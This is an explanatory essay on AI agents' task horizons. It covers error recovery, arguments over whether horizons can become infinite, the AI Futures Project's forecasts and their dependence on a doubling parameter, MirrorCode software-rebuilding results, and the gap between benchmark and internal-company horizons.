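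How long errors stay hidden is easier to measure. In the runs that Hu and colleagues labelled, the median error became evident 17 steps after the agent made it. Of the errors that became evident, 60% did so only at the last step. If the delay stopped growing as tasks got longer, that would suggest agents were close to handling much longer tasks.

The number of steps a repair takes also matters. Dokme and colleagues found that, with a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B used 415, including calls spent on failed attempts. For comparison, the threshold in the earlier example with a 2% error rate was 50 steps per repair. This comparison is rough because the calls include other work on the task and an agent on its own would have no repair plan. Tests should also check whether repairs last, since in one group of tasks, models later undid 13 of the 84 corrections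 they had made with a plan.

Success rates can't replace these measurements. On another set of tasks in the same study, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and some of those errors were duplicate payments. Automated judges also need checking. When Kou and colleagues had people label a sample of OLMo-3's sentences, the estimated share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. When one AI judge labeled the same sentences, the estimated share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

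The horizon itself would be the last warning sign to appear. In the table, its quarterly growth rises from 17% to 24% and then 43% before the sharp increase begins. Faster growth can have other causes, so researchers would also need to know whether agents were correcting their errors sooner.

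## Whether a task horizon can be unbounded

Some forecasters expect task horizons to outgrow any exponential trend for a reason unrelated to errors or repair. Kwa and colleagues give the argument in an appendix. Suppose developers build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can complete. Its success rate doesn't fall below 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential trend gives a finite horizon on every date. If such a system ever arrives, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially by then.

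Kwa and colleagues add that an infinite horizon would not make an AI all-powerful. The AI could finish work that takes people an arbitrarily long time, but it might still be limited to tasks that people can do.

Kwa and colleagues' argument does not specify what would cause the faster growth or when it would start. Horizons could double at a steady pace until the day before the AGI's release and then jump. Reliable recovery might produce the jump, but so might better judgment, better memory or a new training method. The argument for a recovery threshold, by contrast, starts with a mechanism and derives a prediction about horizons from it. So evidence that agents repair their errors badly does not refute Kwa and colleagues' argument, which is also not evidence that recovery has a threshold.

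### A forecast that depends on one number

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses this argument in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model extends METR's trend to predict when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. The forecasters reason that some AI will eventually outperform humans at every task length, so the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity".

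One parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, controls how this happens. Call it d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before. The model measures progress by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate and the first doubling takes D months, an endless series of doublings takes

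D + dD + d²D + … = D / (1 − d)

months, provided that d is below 1. If d is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the series never ends.

The following table starts from METR's latest horizon of 27 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months and a working year of 2,000 hours:

| d | Months to a horizon of one working year | Months to 1,000 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
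| 0.85 | 15 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.92 | 18 | 33 | 45 |
| 1 | 22 | 58 | never |
| 1.05 | 25 | 87 | never |

The dates for a one-year horizon differ by less than a year, but the dates for a thousand-year horizon differ by more than five years. The formula can't be literally right just before the horizon becomes infinite. With d = 0.92, the model's default in late 2025, the horizon exceeds the age of the universe about six weeks before that point.

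Kwa, in a note for METR, calls the infinite-horizon argument a good one but objects that forecasts depend heavily on d, for which there is little data. Changing d can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. For Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's forecasters, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one delayed the predicted date by five years, to 2034. If the exponential doubled about every four months, as horizons had recently been doing, the date was 2030. A better estimate of the current pace can therefore matter almost as much as the shape of the curve.

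How long a horizon an Automated Coder needs also matters. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This change and a shorter estimated doubling time helped move Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

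Past measurements can't settle the value of d. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted trends of different shapes to METR's results and found that they matched the data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. Hilton sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which could steepen the trend without changing what makes long tasks hard. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project replied that they mostly agreed about the data, and that the case for faster growth was conceptual.

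Kokotajlo thought it plausible but unlikely that the recent speed-up was the "ominous uptick" that theory predicts a year or two before horizons become infinite. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where there was no reason to expect superexponential growth. Companies had also begun to use far more reinforcement learning in 2024, which would explain a temporary burst.

The forecasters have since come to rely less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list the disagreement over superexponential growth among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human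 researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, and none of the simple extrapolations they list uses task horizons. One can therefore reject the infinite-horizon argument and still expect very capable AI soon.

### Assuming the conclusion

Critics object that the argument is circular. If no exponential trend can reach AGI, that could mean either that the trend will speed up or that AGI will not come from the methods behind the trend, and we can't determine which from the definition of a horizon.

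The argument that AGI needs an infinite horizon can even be a reason to expect AGI later. Suppose someone predicts AGI in 2028 because an exponential trend reaches a one-month horizon by then. If the argument persuades them, they have learned that the target is further away than they thought, but they have no new reason to expect faster progress.

The argument does work for someone who already expects AGI for other reasons, such as the growth of AI companies' revenue. That person should expect horizons to grow faster at some point. But using that forecast as evidence for AGI would be circular, because it already depends on the expectation of AGI.

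### Success that never reaches zero

A horizon can be infinite only if the success rate stops falling as tasks get longer. Any constant rate of fatal errors prevents this, as it did in the model where repair had to outpace new errors. An AI that completes 99% of tasks that would take a person a million years would complete ten of them in a row only 90% of the time, and 69 in a row only half the time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made the same point about any finite system, however intelligent. Its horizon might grow from ten years to 10,000, but it would still be finite.

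Defenders reply that an enormous finite horizon would be nearly as good as an infinite one. They add that growth would still have to speed up to reach it, but this doesn't follow, because a steady exponential trend would reach any finite horizon that anyone could care about if it lasted. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a million working years in less than eight years.

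Flaws in the tasks can also limit the horizon, because longer tasks have more room for ambiguous instructions or bugs that make success impossible. If each month of work adds a 1% chance of such a flaw, even a perfect agent has a 50% horizon of only 69 months. This limit comes from the test, and one could reasonably define the horizon on an imaginary set of tasks without flaws, though nobody can measure that horizon.

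The horizon can also be defined relative to people, as the longest task on which an AI does at least as well as they do. Under this definition, the horizon is infinite once the AI matches people at every task length, even if both rarely succeed on long tasks. With a fixed success rate, an AI exactly as good as people would have a finite horizon, because people also do worse on longer tasks. The professionals METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so an AI that matched them would have the same one.

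This definition makes the argument valid, but it produces implausible numbers. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a Claude model's fitted success curve with the human one. The horizon in its title is about 3.7 million working years.

The task length at which people overtake an AI depends almost entirely on how steeply each one's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope β of 0.5 in METR's formula, and an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours. People overtake the AI at about one working year if its slope is 0.6, about 420 working years if it is 0.55, and about 30 billion if it is 0.52. If the AI's slope is also 0.5, people never overtake it. Barry's analysis suggested that differences in slope between models may be mostly noise, so a horizon of millions of years could shrink to a few years after a handful of new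 test results.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

METR's eight-hour tasks have more steps than its three-second tasks, and the steps are also harder. The number of steps and their difficulty have different effects on whether a task horizon can be unbounded.

Hilton proposed a simple model in which only hardness matters. Each task consists of n subtasks whose difficulties are random draws from some distribution. An agent's skill on a given attempt is the highest of m draws from the same distribution, and it succeeds if its skill exceeds the difficulty of the hardest subtask. Any of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that it is one of the agent's is

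P(success) = m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + n/m)

This is METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of m subtasks. Yet agents in this model never make slips. They fail long tasks because those tasks are more likely to contain something beyond their ability, so better error recovery would not help. A logistic success curve is therefore not evidence that errors build up.

It is easy to imagine an unbounded task horizon if agents fail only because some subtasks are too hard for them. METR's definition covers tasks that people can do, so there may be a limit to how hard their subtasks get. An agent that could do the hardest subtasks would then complete tasks of any length. If the cause is random slips instead, no amount of skill will make the horizon unbounded as long as there are some slips the agent can't recover from.

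Real agents face both obstacles. Their horizons could rise sharply once their skill exceeds what most human work requires, then grow more slowly once rare fatal errors become the main cause of failure. This would look much like the pattern just past a recovery threshold, but for a different reason.

### What a ten-year task is

METR measures the length of a task by how long it took the people who succeeded at it. This works well for tasks that most experts can finish in an afternoon, but badly for something like Fermat's Last Theorem, which went unproved for more than three centuries until Andrew Wiles proved it after about seven years' work. METR's method would count this as a seven-year task, though few mathematicians could have done it even in a lifetime.

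Suppose ten experts attempt a problem. One solves it after seven years and the others give up after ten. METR's method gives the task a length of seven years, although the group spent 97 years of work on one success. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and Kwa notes that counting them as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths. The increase may be modest for short tasks, but it could exceed the measured length for tasks at the edge of human ability.

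Some research problems take a decade even for the few experts who solve them. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten years on such problems would solve half of them. It would probably be better than any human researcher, even though its horizon is finite. Whether a horizon can be infinite therefore depends on how it is defined. If it is measured relative to people, it becomes infinite once an AI matches them on all tasks. If it is measured as an absolute success rate, some finite horizon is enough to count as AGI, but nobody knows how long that horizon is.

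Long human projects also involve other people, whereas all of METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks in which the agent works with a person over several rounds, so its data provide no evidence for either interpretation.

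### Chaining weeks into a year

Many people find it hard to see why an AI that could reliably do a week's work couldn't do a year's by splitting it into weeks. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that once agents can handle chunks of some length, perhaps eight hours, another agent could divide any well-specified project into chunks of that length. The horizon on such projects would then "just go vertical".

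In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra makes a more careful case that an AI able to consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of work almost always has milestones and a team. Most large software projects may therefore be a set of few-week tasks. Manager agents would assign these tasks, and other agents would do them and keep careful records.

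Whether an agent can complete a long chain of week-long tasks depends on what happens after a week fails. To have an even chance of completing 50 weeks in a row, an agent needs a 98.6% chance of completing each one. With an 80% chance per week and no checks, it would complete all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts.

Suppose the manager inspects each week's work and has the agent redo it if it is bad. If the manager notices 90% of bad weeks, the chance of a sound year rises to 29%. If it notices 99%, the chance is 88%. In both cases the project takes about 62 weeks instead of 50. Chaining therefore still requires recovery, which becomes the job of whoever checks the work, and the project's length is still limited unless they catch every bad week.

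Redoing a week also helps only if the agent can do the work. METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of tasks near its horizon. If one week in fifty contains work the agent can never do, 64% of year-long projects contain at least one such week.

Errors in the goal or the design are harder to handle because each week's work can still meet its own standard. Imagine a year-long version of the billing project. In week 2, the manager agent decides that every customer has one billing address. Over the next 40 weeks, other agents build invoices, refunds and tax reports on that decision, and every part passes its tests. In week 45, someone discovers that large customers have a separate address for each branch, so much of the year's work needs to change.

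A human team would probably have learned this sooner, because people seldom work for months without showing anyone the result. An accountant who saw an early version in week 4 might have asked about the branches. Such feedback also weakens the comparison with hiring. A week's trial predicts how a person will do over several years partly because colleagues will correct them during those years. Performance on short and long tasks is also closely related in people, whereas AI models already do well on many short work trials without being able to do the corresponding jobs.

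Cotra doubts that splitting projects will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months, which would be too long for an agent limited to 80 hours. Cotra thinks the approach might still work for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than people would, but is unsure to what extent.

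If it does work, the measured horizon may not be the right measure to follow. METR doesn't count a task as long when people can trivially split it into independent parts. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person three years, but 30 people could finish in two months, would then count as a two-month task. The horizon in team time might keep growing steadily while the horizon in one person's time rose sharply.

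### Programs that agents have rebuilt

The best evidence on very long tasks comes from tests in which agents rebuild software and can compare their version with the finished original. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code or using the web. The agent can run the original from a command line and see its output. Because it can't translate the source code piece by piece, it has to design a structure for the whole program.

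Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that scored over 99%. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to complete one task that Epoch AI and METR believe would take a person two to 17 weeks. That is 80 to 680 working hours, or 3 to 25 times the longest horizon METR measured in November. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, in several programming languages, and Opus 4.7 also rebuilt a 61,000-line configuration language. The best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

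These results don't give a 50% horizon, because a program counts among the 17 if any run was perfect, and the human times are estimates. The agents never made a perfect copy of eight other programs, and struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

Still, the agents kept a large design coherent through work that would take a person weeks, which would be very unlikely if their errors inevitably built up. Errors are unusually easy to repair in MirrorCode because an agent that is unsure can give the original program some input and compare the results, so very few errors need to stay hidden. In the billing migration, the equivalent would be a finished and correct new database that the agent could query as often as it needed.

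Cotra gives three earlier examples of agents doing work that would take a person weeks or months: writing a web browser, writing a C compiler, and porting a large game. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. They led Cotra to put the horizon on extremely well-specified software above 100 hours, when METR's longest measurement was about 12 hours. Even among the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

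Good feedback could explain the gap between 12 hours and more than 100 by letting agents repair more errors. But a precise specification also removes decisions about what to build, and a compiler or a game port may be easier to divide into parts than METR's tasks. An experiment could separate these explanations by having agents rebuild the same program with different limits on how often they can run the original.

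### Horizons inside AI companies

Horizons estimated from work inside AI companies are much shorter than benchmark horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their internal work to estimate horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, both at 80% success. Naam puts the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 110 times the internal ones. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than that scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

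Naam estimated benchmark horizons for the models the companies used by converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. METR's own measurements allow a rough check. A 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours if the usual ratio holds, which is about 17 to 25 times OpenAI's internal figure and 30 to 45 times Google's. The gap is therefore large even without Naam's conversion, though its exact size is uncertain.

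The choice of an 80% success rate may account for much of the difference between horizons on benchmarks and on internal tasks. Naam discusses the criticism that some internal tasks may be impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but nobody does that for the requests employees make at work. Suppose an agent's success on possible tasks decays at a constant rate. If 15% of tasks are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to about a quarter of its former length, while its 50% horizon falls by only a quarter. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to about one eighteenth, and at 20% it is zero. Impossible tasks would therefore affect a comparison of 50% horizons much less.

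The internal figures still matter, because an employee who hands an agent an impossible or badly explained task has to deal with the result, and a good colleague would have said something was wrong. Kwa warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. As horizons lengthen, agents may also need help less often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes people longer to sort out.

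The internal figures and the MirrorCode results can both be right, because an agent may have a horizon of weeks when rebuilding a program and of minutes when handling varied office tasks. In an extreme example Kwa gives from outside software, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The idea of a horizon barely applies to such tasks, because their length doesn't separate the ones a model can do from the ones it can't.

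If AI agents ever reach an unlimited horizon, they will therefore probably reach it first on a narrow set of well-specified tasks. They would still fall short of the AGI in Kwa and colleagues' argument, which must succeed at everything experts can do.

### Limits that better repair would not remove

Some long tasks need judgment about what is worth doing, and METR's agents did worst at this kind of judgment. A research agent that spends a year on an unimportant question may make no error that any check would reveal.

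Memory is another limit on task length. A year's work produces far more text than a model can keep in its context, so the agent has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. No one knows how soon models will learn continually from their work as well as people do, though Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that this will happen within a few years.

Feedback can also be too slow. An agent that designs a ten-year study of a drug can't find out how patients are doing in year eight any sooner than people can. Even if it repairs every other error, it may discover the most important one too late to fix.

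Very long tasks could also take an agent years to complete. In the MirrorCode run that took 14 hours, Opus 4.7 worked between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. At the same speed and price, a task that would take a person 1,000 working years would cost between $0.7 million and $6.3 million and take an agent between 5 and 40 years, running continuously. For a company, the wait would be a bigger obstacle than the price. Agents working in parallel could shorten the wait, but only on tasks they could divide among themselves.

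People would lose the ability to measure the task horizon long before it became unbounded. Each time the horizon doubles, new tasks become more expensive to build and to time. Kokotajlo feared in December 2025 that METR would have almost given up measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody could then tell whether they were heading for infinity or still doubling at a steady pace.
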